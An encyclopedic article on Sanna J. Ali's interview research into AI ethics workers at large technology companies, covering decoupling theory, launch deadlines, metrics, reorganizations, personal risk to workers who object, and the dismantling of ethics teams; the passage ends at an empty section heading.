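# Sanna J. Ali on AI ethics workers in technology companies

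## Sanna Ali, the interview study and the theory behind it

Sanna J. Ali is a policy analyst at Stanford University who has studied how large technology companies act on their promises about the ethics of artificial intelligence. She focuses on AI ethics workers, the people whose job is to find and reduce harms in a company's AI products, whatever their job title. They may be engineers, social scientists or program managers. Many work on teams called Responsible AI, the industry's usual label for work on fairness, transparency, accountability and safety in AI products. Others work on Trust and Safety or "civic integrity" teams.

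Companies created many of these jobs under pressure in the late 2010s. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, a political consultancy was found to hold the data of millions of Facebook users. The scandal fed a wider backlash against the industry that journalists called the "techlash". Companies responded by publishing AI principles, hiring social scientists and building software tools that test models for bias. Critics soon called much of this ethics washing, meaning that a company invents or exaggerates a concern for ethics to protect its reputation. The debate included little evidence from the people who held the jobs. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) provided some in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, based on 25 interviews. They found that ethics workers lack the authority, resources and incentives to change products, and that workers who object bear the risk personally.

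Ali wrote the paper with Angèle Christin, who teaches communication at Stanford and supervised her doctorate; Andrew Smart, a researcher at Google; and Riitta Katila, a Stanford professor of management science. They published it in June 2023 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. That December, Ali, Christin and colleagues restated the findings for policymakers in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

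Ali worked in the technology industry before she studied it. Her Stanford Cyber Policy Center biography, *Sanna Ali*, lists degrees in science, technology and society and in computer science, followed by user experience research (the study of how people use a product) at Meta, Amazon and Pinterest. During her doctorate she held a Google Policy Fellowship at the Center for Democracy and Technology in Washington. After finishing her PhD in communication in 2023, she moved to AI policy at the Cyber Policy Center and at Stanford's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab). The FAccT paper is the only publication in the biography, and she seems to have published no papers or posts on ethics workers since the brief.

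The research on ethics workers forms one half of Ali's dissertation, *Relational work, post-bureaucracy, and inequality in Silicon Valley* (2023). The other half concerns WeWork, which rents out shared offices. Both halves examine relational labor, the effort of building and maintaining good relations at work, in "post-bureaucratic" workplaces, where people get things done through influence and discussion more than through rank. At WeWork, Ali studied the "culture workers" and argued that their emotional effort holds together a scattered form of working life. In both cases she asks how this labor burdens the people who do it, with particular attention to racial and gender inequality.

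In her dissertation, Ali also argues that companies' search for legitimacy, meaning acceptance by outsiders, makes their ethics practices alike and so narrows what they attempt. The joint paper does not develop this claim. Sociologists call such convergence isomorphism, and *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) had already described one way it happens. Companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch, so they mostly see each other's public scandals and the public responses to them, such as white papers, blog posts and new ethics initiatives. They imitate those responses, and the whole industry ends up with the same blind spots. Metcalf, Moss and boyd call this "blinkered isomorphism", after the blinkers on a pony. If they are right, the number of companies with published AI principles reflects imitation as much as commitment.

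### The interviews and their limits

Ali and colleagues began by attending about 40 hours of talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics in 2022. They then drew up a list of 85 professionals, adding names to vary position, background and type of company, and found more people through participants' referrals and LinkedIn's recommendations. They contacted more than 150 people in all, and fewer than one in six gave an interview. Many refused because of non-disclosure agreements, company lawyers' advice or privacy concerns, and some gave no reason.

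Ali did every interview herself, by video call, for 30 to 70 minutes. Four participants would not let her record them because they saw a risk to their jobs, so those interviews exist only as detailed notes. The authors changed the names of people and companies. All but one of the 25 participants had a graduate degree, 60% identified as men, about half identified as white, and most were between their late 20s and mid-40s. The companies had from about 6,000 employees to hundreds of thousands, so the study does not cover start-ups.

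Four of the 25 interviewees worked in machine learning without a focus on responsible AI. Ali and colleagues included them to hear from the kind of colleague ethics workers have to deal with. In the policy brief, however, they call all 25 "AI ethics practitioners". Stanford HAI's news article *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023) gives the correct number, 21.

A sample like this is useful for learning how an obstacle works. When a worker explains that a product team asked for advice only after training its model, the reader learns what went wrong, in what order, and why nobody could fix it before the launch. Twenty-one such accounts cannot establish how many companies work this way, and the authors mostly write "many", "several" or "multiple participants" where a survey would give a percentage. The refusals make any estimate harder still. People with a grievance may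 have been more willing to talk, which would make the industry look worse than it is, but the strictest non-disclosure agreements may have silenced the people with the worst stories. Ali told participants beforehand that she was interested in organizational barriers, which invites accounts of trouble. The 40 hours of observation do not correct for any of this, because the authors spent them at industry and academic events and not in product meetings.

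HAI helped pay for the study with a seed grant and later publicized it. Smart was at Google throughout, and by the time of the brief he worked in its Responsible AI Impact Lab, so one of the four authors had a job similar to those the study examined. The authors disguised the companies, so readers cannot tell whether Google was among them.

### Decoupling

Ali and colleagues explain the interview findings using neo-institutional theory, a branch of sociology concerned with how organizations respond to outside expectations. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations often adopt formal structures to gain legitimacy, while daily work continues independently of those structures. Decoupling is the gap between an organization's stated policy, its daily practice and the results it says it wants. Ali and colleagues give the example of a school where the principal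 introduces a policy to improve teaching but is seldom in the classroom, and the teachers decide what happens there.

When a school adopts a new policy, teachers may ignore it, which leaves a gap between policy and practice. Or they may follow it while pupils learn no more than before, and the school may play down its measures of achievement so that nobody finds out. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, whose 2012 review Ali and her co-authors rely on, call this second problem a gap between means and ends. A technology company has a gap between policy and practice if it publishes a fairness principle that no team applies. If every team runs a fairness test but the product still treats the same people unfairly, the gap is between means and ends.

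Ali and her coauthors expect to find the gap between means and ends in AI ethics. When outsiders are watching, a company that plainly ignores its own policy looks dishonest, so it has good reason to put the policy into some kind of practice, but outsiders have a much harder time seeing whether the practice works. Bromley and Powell thought this kind of decoupling most common where results are hard to measure, where people inside the organization champion a cause from outside, and where the organization faces conflicting demands. AI ethics fits this description well. There is no agreed measure of a fair product, ethics workers carry outside critics' concerns into the company, and investors want frequent releases while the public wants fairness.

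The interviews support this only in part. Much of what the workers described was a gap between policy and practice, such as a team that would not take part in a review or a recommendation that nobody acted on. Ali and colleagues conflate this with a gap between means and ends in the policy brief, where they illustrate a disconnect between means and ends with companies that released principles and hardly changed their operations. The claim could still hold if one counts the ethics team itself as the practice, since the company then kept its promise by hiring people and giving them tools, while its products stayed the same. But showing a gap between means and ends requires evidence about the ends, and the study has no data on how any product affected its users.

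Bromley and Powell also predicted that an organization would keep such activities apart from its core business. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) reports a small check of this prediction. Ali and her coauthors wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six answered, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. Six acquaintances prove little, and the paper leaves the question to later research. Still, product managers are the people an ethics worker most needs to reach.

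### The ethics entrepreneur

If formal policy does not reach the product, change has to come from elsewhere, and Ali and her coauthors look to individuals. They draw on the idea of the institutional entrepreneur, whom the sociologist Paul DiMaggio described in 1988 as someone who sees a new institution as a chance to realize an interest they value highly and has the resources to build it. Such a person must first break with the accepted way of working and then make the alternative routine. This requires allies, and skill in presenting the change as something they want too. Part of the job is what management scholars call theorization, or naming a failing in the organization and making the case for a particular remedy. When the effort succeeds, policy, practice and results are aligned again.

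The authors use "ethics entrepreneur" to mean an ethics worker who lacks formal authority and so must persuade others to make each change. Persuasion already plays a large role in Silicon Valley companies, which tend to be flat and to make decisions more by discussion than by rank. One participant, whom the authors call Dave, would ask around to find out who had the most influence on a product team before he presented his results. Another, Kate, very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead told them she was there to help them make a better product.

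The word "entrepreneur" fits Ali's participants slightly awkwardly, because DiMaggio's entrepreneurs have "sufficient resources" and a shortage of resources is one of the participants' main complaints. How much they achieve by persuasion depends on whom they are trying to persuade. They told Ali that they had found curious and empathetic colleagues in some teams and had stopped trying to work with others.

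Persuasion may also change what the worker asks for. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a later study of AI ethics and governance professionals, reports that staff without authority over products make progress by appealing to regulation and product quality, and that the resulting ethics leaves little room for moral questions unrelated to either. Emanuel Moss, who wrote *Owning Ethics* with Metcalf and boyd, said in Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020) that many of the most stubborn social harms come from products that work exactly as intended. Kate's approach does little to help her address those harms.

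Accounts differ on when the theory entered the study. According to the 2023 article from Stanford HAI, Ali drew on earlier research on the industry to hypothesize that leaders' principles would be decoupled from product teams and that ethics workers would have to "sell" their services as entrepreneurs, and many of her predictions came true. In the conference paper, Ali and colleagues write that they started with fairly open questions about tools, relationships and structure, analyzed the answers from the ground up, and then went back over them with neo-institutional theory in mind. They call this method abductive analysis, which means working back and forth between observations and possible theories.

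Whether the theory came before or after the interviews affects how strongly they support it. A successful prediction is evidence for a theory because it could have failed, though it is weaker evidence when the same person makes the prediction and conducts the interviews. A theory chosen after the interviews fits them partly because the researchers picked one that would. Going by the researchers' own methods section, which is the better authority on the order, decoupling is an interpretation of the interviews that other studies still have to test.

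### Ethics washing and "ethics owners"

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* calls the ethics washing interpretation "overly simplistic". Ethics washing implies bad faith, whereas decoupling can happen without it. A chief executive may sincerely support a fairness principle, but it will have little effect if engineers and managers earn promotions by launching products. If an ethics team exists purely for show, its advice should never change a product. Ali's participants said that products did change, though unevenly, where a worker had found the right ally.

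That is fair evidence against the crudest version of the charge, but it does little to clear the companies. Ali and colleagues suggest that ethics workers may have lacked authority and resources because their role was meant to be symbolic, and interviews with those workers cannot establish what executives intended. A company could set up a team for show even if the people in it took the job seriously.

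Metcalf and colleagues had already taken the discussion inside the companies by interviewing 17 people, most of them team leaders or more senior staff. They called these people "ethics owners" because in corporate language the person responsible for a project "owns" it. Nearly all cited outside pressure as a main reason their jobs existed. The three researchers thought the trouble lay in beliefs that the industry takes for granted. One is meritocracy, which leads people who have succeeded in technology to trust themselves to judge its ethics and to dismiss critics who don't know the technical details. Another is technological solutionism, the assumption that an ethical problem has a technical fix. The last is market fundamentalism, which in practice means that ethics must not reduce profits.

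An ethics owner who works within these beliefs can end up strengthening them, for instance with a checklist that lets a team feel it has finished with ethics. Metcalf and colleagues compared this danger to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had concluded that NASA's engineers and managers followed their risk procedures responsibly and in doing so came to treat warning signs as normal.

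Ali and colleagues present their study as a continuation of this work. They look for the concrete roadblocks in which the beliefs appear, such as launch deadlines, performance metrics and the constant reshuffling of teams. This change of focus affects the choice of remedy. If the roadblocks are the main problem, a company could achieve a good deal by giving ethics workers authority and making an early review compulsory, but if the beliefs are, the compulsory review will become another checklist. Neither set of interviews shows which is the main problem. Only a few of Ali's participants worked at companies with a compulsory early review, and nobody compared those companies' products with those of other companies.

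### Doubts about the "gap"

In *The Gaps that Never Were*, Ruster and Davis (2025) question whether "gap" is the right metaphor for the distance between principles and practice. They observe that the field has produced many toolkits, guidelines and frameworks to bridge it, yet the problem persists. Their criticism has less force against Ali and her co-authors, who attribute the distance to power and incentives and do not expect a toolkit to close it.

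*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026), which cites the work on ethics entrepreneurs, offers a more detailed challenge. Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed 14 people who design, study or govern AI systems against human trafficking, in law enforcement, business, research and survivor support. They argue that people work out what a principle means as they deal with particular data and users, rather than carrying out principles already settled at the top of an organization. A concern can also fail at several stages, because someone has to notice it, judge it important enough, have the means to act on it, and get it built into the system in a form that lasts. One participant, who worked on data-driven investigations, had almost nothing to say when the interviewer asked whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling. A team developing a screening tool for workers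 considered collecting photographs but decided against it because they judged the risk of harm too great, although frontline practitioners supported the idea.

For the companies Ali studied, the paper is less of a rebuttal than its title suggests. Do-Ngoc and Carmel accept that commercial incentives and weak authority can plausibly explain the divergence in commercial technology firms. They are trying to explain why people who share a moral purpose still reach different judgments. Ali's participants do support Do-Ngoc and Carmel on one point. The participants reported that neither the law nor their employers had settled what "fairness" should mean in machine learning, and a company can hardly carry out a policy whose content is undecided.

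Do-Ngoc and Carmel's stages also show a limit of Ali's sample. Ethics workers, whose job is to notice harms, can describe a concern that a manager overruled, but interviews with them will tend to miss harms that nobody in the company noticed.

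## Lack of authority, launch deadlines, metrics and reorganizations

The ethics workers Ali interviewed met little open opposition. They described engineers and product managers as mostly "agreeable", and Kate said people usually told her they were happy to take part. Yet product teams often did not use their advice. Some people became defensive when an ethics worker raised a concern. Others acknowledged the concern but said they would do nothing about it, or tried to pass all the work back to the ethics worker, who knew the model less well than the team that had built it.

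These colleagues could easily agree with the advice, but many could not spare the time or money to act on it. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* attributes the problem largely to a lack of support from senior leaders. It also describes launch deadlines, performance metrics and frequent reorganizations as barriers in the companies' daily work.

### Missing support from leadership

Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker at a large technology company, said that sometimes no vice president would back the ethics team when an ethical issue threatened a product launch. Senior people had no incentive to do so. A vice president who supports a delay has to answer for the missed date but gets no credit for any harm the delay prevents, because nobody sees it.

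Ayesha, who had worked at several companies, pointed out that leaders must have supported the work to some extent, or her team would not have existed. She also wanted them to pay for time and staff to label data, require reviews early in development, and give ethics workers the authority to insist on changes before a launch.

Ali also spoke to Siva, a director at a large technology company whose job did not involve ethics. He bristled when she asked whether he had ever consulted the company's fairness team. He said he had never needed to, and that a small team could not keep auditing every product. Each team had its own standards and launch reviews. He said he had never noticed an ethical problem shortly before or after a launch, because the company was "well-managed". However, academics had repeatedly criticized his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

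Siva had a point about capacity, since a small team cannot check everything a large company releases. But if product teams decide whether they need help, those that see no problem won't ask for it.

Some managers may not know whom to ask, since five of the six who answered the authors' informal inquiry had not heard of an ethics team at their company. The "agreeable" colleagues may therefore be unusually sympathetic, because ethics workers can only describe the people they have managed to reach.

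Ali's participants saw product managers as the people who decide, but product managers describe their own power differently. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers about generative AI. They mostly saw themselves as upholding standards set by more senior people. Some, usually at larger companies, assumed another team was handling ethics. One, called Peter, said he trusted that his colleagues had already approved a tool as responsible. An ethics worker may therefore be waiting for a decision from a product manager who thinks the ethics team has already made it.

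Smith and colleagues also surveyed 303 people in product roles. Respondents who reported that leaders were committed to responsible AI had about two to four times the odds of having adopted a given practice, such as bias testing or an audit. That fits what Ayesha and Morgan said, although the survey cannot show that the leaders caused the difference. Respondents were also reporting on their own conduct, and managers have an interest in saying that the real decision lies higher up. Weak support is at least a common complaint, which Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) found in more than 120 of the 161 studies they reviewed in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*.

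### Launch deadlines

Product managers control most of the time and money that ethics work needs. John, another participant, said a team might have to pay for a new dataset to replace a faulty one, people to relabel the old one, or staff to test whether the model treats groups fairly. If the company had set nothing aside for this, ethics workers tried to persuade the product team to pay out of its project budget.

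Ethics workers struggled to get enough time before launches. Sam, who had left a large technology company for a non-profit, said that nobody was hostile to her suggestions, but teams told her they had to launch. Leaders set launch dates with investors' expectations in mind, and product managers had to meet those dates. According to Stanford HAI, the manager in charge sometimes refused when ethics teams asked for a delay to fix a problem. Jae, one of the product managers in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, explained that promotions and rewards depend heavily on shipping products.

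An ethics review causes less delay when it takes place early. Suppose a team plans to rank job applicants with a model that learns from the company's past hiring decisions. An ethics worker who sees the plan can suggest using other data or having the model predict something else, and the team can change the plan after a conversation. Once the team has trained the model, following the same suggestion means collecting data, retraining and repeating the tests, perhaps days before launch. Participants said that teams often consulted them at this late stage, and that they then had to rush to fix what they could, if they could fix anything.

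Ethics workers had better experiences when a team came to them while still designing the product. Gabriel, who has a background in philosophy, thought that early contact would remove most of the anger, because teams mainly resented the delay. He also wondered why a team would come to ethics review so late. Ali and colleagues suggest that ethics and product development follow separate logics that keep them apart. Another, plainer explanation is that nobody made the team come earlier, and a manager with a deadline has good reason to postpone a meeting that will probably create more work.

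The teams that came for review early may also have been the ones that cared most. If so, some of the success that participants credited to early review was due to the teams' own commitment, and a company that forced reluctant teams to come early would see less success.

Deadlines do not always come first. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), most of the practitioners interviewed said they left fairness out of their decisions and concentrated on performance, usability or delivery dates, but a few treated fairness as a core value and extended the deadline when they could not guarantee it. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), Olson, Fischer and colleagues found that only 22 of 180 software practitioners named release deadlines as the top priority for new features.

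### Metrics

A company's North Star metric is the main number it uses to judge its success, such as revenue or monthly users. Teams have smaller targets that contribute to it. Some product teams assumed that making a model fairer would make it less accurate or reduce revenue, so ethics workers had to calm these fears before discussing the problem itself. Dave often heard the worry about accuracy but said that ethics suggestions had not made models worse in practice.

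James faced a more demanding version of the same problem while interning at a large technology company during his PhD. The company made its money from engagement, the time and attention users give to a platform. His team studied whether to "throttle" the product, or restrict its use, to prevent harm. They had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving the product alone than by restricting it.

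The restriction pays for itself if *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *c* is the revenue the company gives up, *L* is what a harmful incident would cost it, and *p* is how much the restriction reduces the chance of such an incident. For example, if the restriction costs $1 million a year and an incident would cost $200 million, the restriction is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of an incident by more than half a percentage point.

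A company can estimate *c* fairly quickly with an A/B test, which gives only some users the restricted version, but it has no comparable way to detect a half-point change in the chance of a rare event. James's team also lacked the data systems to look for evidence. He never saw anyone produce the kind of proof the company wanted, so the company carried on as before.

Another flaw in the test is that *L* includes only the company's losses. If a product harms people who never sue, complain publicly or stop using it, the harm hardly affects the calculation, however well James's team documents it.

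Someone once told Dave that getting the chief executive to adopt a North Star metric for ethics or fairness would change everything. Such a metric would give teams a reason to care, but somebody would have to choose it, and several ethics workers were already struggling to choose metrics. They were spending time on measurement that they could have spent on practices likely to reduce harm.

When ethics workers recommended fairness toolkits, software that shows how well a model works for different demographic groups, engineers wanted to know what score to aim for, such as 80% or 85%. The question was reasonable, since engineers have to build to a specification, but often neither the law nor the company set a target.

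It also leaves open what the score should measure. A model that is 98% accurate for one group and 86% accurate for another passes an 85% minimum, but its error rate is seven times as high for the second group. A company might still want to release the model if it benefits both groups. Participants asked how large a difference would then be acceptable, which a toolkit cannot determine.

Product managers report the same uncertainty. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, 77% said that a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like was a challenge for them or their team, about twice as many as cited a lack of incentives. This complicates an explanation based mainly on power, because ethics workers with the authority to stop launches would still have to decide how much unfairness justifies stopping one.

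### Reorganizations

Large technology companies often rearrange their teams in what workers call "reorgs". The practice suits Agile development, a way of building software in small pieces with frequent releases and changes of direction. James said managers treated the company's structure much as they treated its platform, changing something slightly, looking at the metrics and changing it again.

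One intern's team had three different bosses during his three months there. He could not find out what people had learned before he arrived, and knowing this would have helped him avoid repeating projects others had already tried.

Reorganizations are especially disruptive for ethics workers, who depend on persuasion rather than the authority a manager keeps when moving to a new team. An ethics worker may have spent months learning which engineer the others listen to, and has to start again when that engineer leaves.

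The interview evidence for this barrier is thinner than for the other two. Several participants mentioned frequent reorganizations, but the detailed account comes from an intern, who would have known little of the company's history regardless of who managed them. Ali and colleagues say reorganizations could damage working relationships but do not trace a particular case. The reorganizations they describe are ordinary reshuffles, which are less drastic than closing or moving a whole ethics team.

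### Persuasion and its uneven results

Ethics workers responded to these obstacles with persuasion. A team's manager and an engineer who knew the team helped Dave look for influential allies. Ayesha tried to stay on good terms with engineers by messaging them often enough to make progress but not so often that she annoyed them. Kate considered "fairness" a loaded word, so she presented ethics as product quality. She also learned each team's jargon. Others made their testing tools as easy to use as possible so that busy teams would have less reason to refuse.

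Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, asked 16 practitioners what had led companies to take responsible AI more seriously. They found no steps that were guaranteed to work, and the strategies open to people depended on their position.

Persuasion works with some teams and not others, so it also affects which products get attention. Some of Ali's participants gave up on indifferent teams, which is sensible when time is limited, but a team's friendliness has little to do with how much harm its product might do. An ethics worker might learn to avoid a division like Siva's, with its record of public criticism.

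Easy-to-use tools have a different weakness. They help only if a team already wants to test its model. The engineers who asked about 80% or 85% did want to, but they still needed someone to talk through what the result meant.

The quality argument works best when a harm is also a defect. If speech recognition software fails for people with certain accents, the company loses customers, and both the ethics worker and the product manager want to fix it. The argument can even support removing an AI feature that works badly for everyone.

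It does little about the harms that Moss described, which come from products that work as intended. If software infers employees' moods from their faces, for example, making it more accurate might improve the product and make the surveillance worse. An ethics worker who gained the team's trust by promising a better product would then find it awkward to give the right advice, which is that the product shouldn't exist.

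Several of Ali's participants raised an example in which the best solution was not to use AI for a feature. A consultant who had advised a number of technology companies argued that because investors fund products on speculation, companies can release harmful things that nobody needs, such as "better ads". A product manager whose promotion depends on the launch is unlikely to agree with such objections, however tactfully an ethics worker raises them. Deng and colleagues add that relying too heavily on profit can reduce responsible AI to branding.

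*To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) surveyed practitioners about AI systems that their organizations had abandoned, and about systems that they thought their organizations should have abandoned but did not. It also asked who took part in the decision, which matters because an ethics worker may join a project only after others have decided whether to build it.

### Resistance inside one organization

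Ali relied on what ethics workers told her about their colleagues. Nahar, Yang et al. (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, observed such colleagues at work. Between April and November 2023, they followed a technology organization that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible AI (RAI) practices. They attended three meetings of its governance team, eight project meetings and four working sessions between a governance team member and a data scientist. They also interviewed two governance team members and three data scientists, and spoke informally with two developers. In all, they observed about 22 hours of work.

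The governance team was active and helpful, providing templates, training and personal coaching and bringing in outside researchers. Most data scientists still did as little as they could. One skipped a template's sections on fairness and validation and filled in only what helped with her immediate task. Another team completed its forms afterwards to show clients that it had complied. In the project meetings that the governance team attended, responsible AI came up once, in passing. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately said the project had none.

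These people sound much less agreeable than the ones Ali's participants described. The organizations may have differed, but the method probably matters too. Colleagues can be pleasant to an ethics worker and then ignore the template, and a researcher who attends their meetings is more likely to notice. The study also suggests a problem that more authority or time alone would not solve. Some data scientists did not believe the subject had anything to do with their work. The researchers suspected that news coverage had led these data scientists to associate it only with race and gender and overlook risks such as privacy violations.

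Nahar and colleagues then tried to change such people's minds with "sticky stories", short fictional accounts, written by a language model, of severe and surprising harm that a practitioner's own system might cause. In one, a maintenance system keeps postponing repairs to a building's accessibility elevator because hardly anyone uses it, until the elevator breaks down and traps a disabled employee. Unlike Kate, who avoided ethical language to win people over, Nahar and colleagues confronted practitioners with a specific victim.

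The researchers tested the stories on 29 practitioners, most of whom were not already advocates of responsible AI. Each participant looked for possible harms in their own project twice, first without stories and then with either sticky stories or ordinary ones that the same model had written from a simple prompt.

| | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on first task, without stories | 7.5 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
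| Average time on second task, with stories | 8.3 minutes | 16.6 minutes |
| New categories of harm found in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

One participant, who developed code-generation tools, began by saying they did not really believe in responsible AI and listed no harms. After reading the sticky stories, the participant called one very implausible but recognized that a model could work less well on code from non-English speakers.

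The difference between the groups is large for such a small experiment, but it is in attention during a single session. Participants spent some of the extra time reading, since they could ask for more stories, and one spent 31 minutes on five. The researchers counted surprise as a sign of critical reflection, although they had designed the sticky stories to be surprising. A researcher was present throughout, and because everyone did the task without stories first, practice or fatigue may have affected the second result.

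Two months later, the researchers wrote to 25 participants, and nine replied. The six of them who had read sticky stories described changes such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection or checking labels more strictly. Nobody verified these reports, and the experiment did not test whether a practitioner who had found a new harm could get a product manager to delay a launch over it.

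## The personal risk of raising concerns, and cuts to ethics teams

When persuasion fails, an ethics worker can drop the concern or take it to someone more senior. Ali's participants often had to make that choice alone and expected to face the consequences alone. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* calls this the individualization of risk, meaning that the risk of raising an ethical problem shifts from the organization to the worker who raises it.

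### How the risk becomes personal

The argument starts from the lack of a required ethics review for every product. Without one, a worker who recommends a delay is choosing to get in the way, whereas a reviewer in a required process would be doing an assigned job. Sam said that being loud about putting on the brakes was "a risky thing to do". It was not part of the process, and she had to appeal to leadership.

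Objecting also carries a career risk because companies judge people by launches and metrics. An engineer who spends two weeks looking into a fairness concern has two weeks less to improve the metrics her promotion depends on. An ethics worker who asks for a delay threatens the promotions of colleagues whose goodwill she will need on the next project. If the delay prevents harm, neither she nor a vice president who backed it gets credit.

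An employer could make up for this by rewarding people who object, or at least protecting them. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, realized that if a problem surfaced around a launch, he would be the one to see it and would "basically need to be the whistleblower". He saw no protections for himself and felt that nobody acknowledged the stress, so he left. He also pointed out that the people who have to tell a team to cancel a launch are often too junior to make that decision.

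The evidence is weakest on how employers treat people who object. Ali and colleagues describe a fear of punishment, but they report no case of an employer dismissing, demoting or passing over a participant for raising a concern. Dave left before the incident he was worried about. Participants' reluctance to be recorded or identified suggests that the fear was common, though non-disclosure agreements may explain some of that reluctance.

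Even if no employer ever retaliates, a worker who fears being punished for objecting may keep quiet, and the product then launches as though nobody had seen a problem. Dave founded his employer's ethics work, and the company lost him without taking any action against him.

### Workers from marginalized backgrounds

Ali and her coauthors also argue that workers from marginalized backgrounds bear more of this risk. They draw mainly on the account of Ayesha, a Black woman who was studying for a PhD. In her experience, the people who treated AI ethics as a vocation were those with marginalized identities, because the work "hits differently" for someone who has faced discrimination. She often felt she had to speak up when she thought something terrible was happening in her team or the wider company.

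Some of the pushback she received in professional settings reminded her of white supremacist and misogynist threads on Reddit. She attributed part of the antagonism to an engineering culture in which people feel free to tear each other down. She could not end such a conversation in her position, and had to stay diplomatic and graceful.

Ayesha's account suggests that the risk could be unequal in two ways. People who have faced discrimination may object more often, which would expose them to more risk even if each objection were equally risky for everyone. Colleagues may also respond to them with more hostility, which would make each objection riskier for them. A company could reduce the first inequality by getting other employees to speak up more, but this would do little about the hostility.

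Many participants also mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist who co-led Google's ethical AI team. She left in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Her departure helps explain the participants' fear, since people at other companies knew about it and took it as a warning. It is weaker evidence that marginalized workers suffer more for objecting to a product, because it was a single case and the dispute was over a publication rather than a launch.

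Many participants said marginalized people were more exposed to these pressures, but the paper gives a detailed first-hand account only from Ayesha. Dave, who is white, felt the pressure strongly enough to leave his job. Ali's sample was too small to compare groups, and she did not collect data on promotions or dismissals. Her interviews are good evidence that some people carry this extra burden, and they explain how it might arise. To find out how common it is, researchers would need to compare what happens to different people who raise similar objections.

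### A survey that points the other way

Olson and colleagues provide some comparative evidence that at first seems to contradict Ali. They surveyed 217 software practitioners through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. They asked the 123 who reported ethical issues in their employer's software about their own influence, and 75 felt that their opinions on ethical issues were valued. Women were more likely than men to feel this way, and Black respondents more likely than white respondents.

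Women reported taking ethical concerns to senior colleagues more often than men did. Black and South Asian respondents were more likely than white respondents to say that their input had influenced the final product.

However, the make-up of the sample makes these differences hard to interpret. After a first round of 150 responses, the researchers recruited more women, people of color and people from the Global South. More than half of the final sample were either white men from the Global North (62) or Black women from the Global South (61). The researchers found a strong association between race and country of residence, with a Cramér's V above 0.8 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always go together).

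Comparing Black and white respondents in this survey therefore largely means comparing countries. Seventy-two respondents were South African, and Olson and her coauthors suggest that South African workplaces may be more open to ethical concerns because corporate governance there considers employees and communities as well as shareholders, and because of Ubuntu, a philosophy of communal responsibility. They did not test either explanation.

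A Black woman at a South African company may also be in a very different position from Ayesha, who described being an outsider in Silicon Valley's male-dominated engineering culture. And people can feel that colleagues value their opinions and still miss a promotion for expressing them. Olson and her coauthors did not ask about promotions, dismissals or retaliation, so their results do little to test Ali's claim about personal risk. But the results do give a reason not to assume that women and Black workers have less say on ethics everywhere.

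The survey gives better evidence on how often people manage to change anything. Thirty of 121 respondents said they could rarely or never intervene when they noticed an ethical issue. Of the 116 who answered a question about raising concerns with senior colleagues, 31 said doing so rarely or never influenced the product. Those who spoke up more often also tended to report more influence. Olson and her coauthors suggest that people whose concerns are ignored may stop raising them, which would fit Ali's argument. Alternatively, people in more powerful jobs may both speak up more and have more influence.

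The answers about priorities only partly support the argument. Of the 22 respondents who put release deadlines first, 14 said this priority interfered with the treatment of ethical issues, as did 14 of the 25 who put investors' expectations first. These groups are small, and even if the 22 were a random sample, the true share reporting interference could be anywhere from about 43% to 80%.

By contrast, 103 of the 180 who answered said their employer gave most weight to high-quality standards, a category that included performance, safety and accessibility. Some may have chosen it because it sounded respectable. But the respondents worked for more than 100 companies of many kinds, and the pressure to launch may be stronger at the large technology companies where Ali's participants worked.

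### Closing, moving and dispersing teams

A team can reduce the risk its members take when they raise concerns. A manager can object on a junior worker's behalf, and colleagues can confirm that a concern is serious. This protection lasts only as long as the company keeps the team, and since 2022 several companies have closed, moved or broken up teams that worked on ethics or safety.

If a company closes an ethics team and dismisses its members, the work stops unless somebody else takes it over. A team that moves to another division keeps its expertise, but it has a new boss and may find it harder to reach the engineers. If the company spreads the members among product teams, they may get the early contact with developers that Ali's participants wanted. But their managers will be responsible for launching products, and there may be nobody left to compare problems across products.

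The most drastic cut was at Twitter, which dismissed nearly all of its machine learning ethics team in November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company. Twitter was laying off about half of its staff at the time, so cost-cutting explains part of the decision, but the ethics team lost a much larger share of its people than the company as a whole. In early 2023, Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team, which had helped product teams apply the company's AI principles. It kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules. Losing people who worked directly with designers and engineers could widen the gap between Microsoft's policy and its practice.

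Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in 2023 and moved most of the members to work on generative AI. In *硅谷大厂又不需要伦理学家了*, a commentary from the research institute of the Chinese technology company Tencent, 波波夫 (2026) attributes the breakup to the wish to develop large models faster and says that ethics review at Meta became a rubber stamp. Supporting the claim about ethics review would require evidence of what reviewers asked for and what Meta changed.

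### OpenAI in 2026

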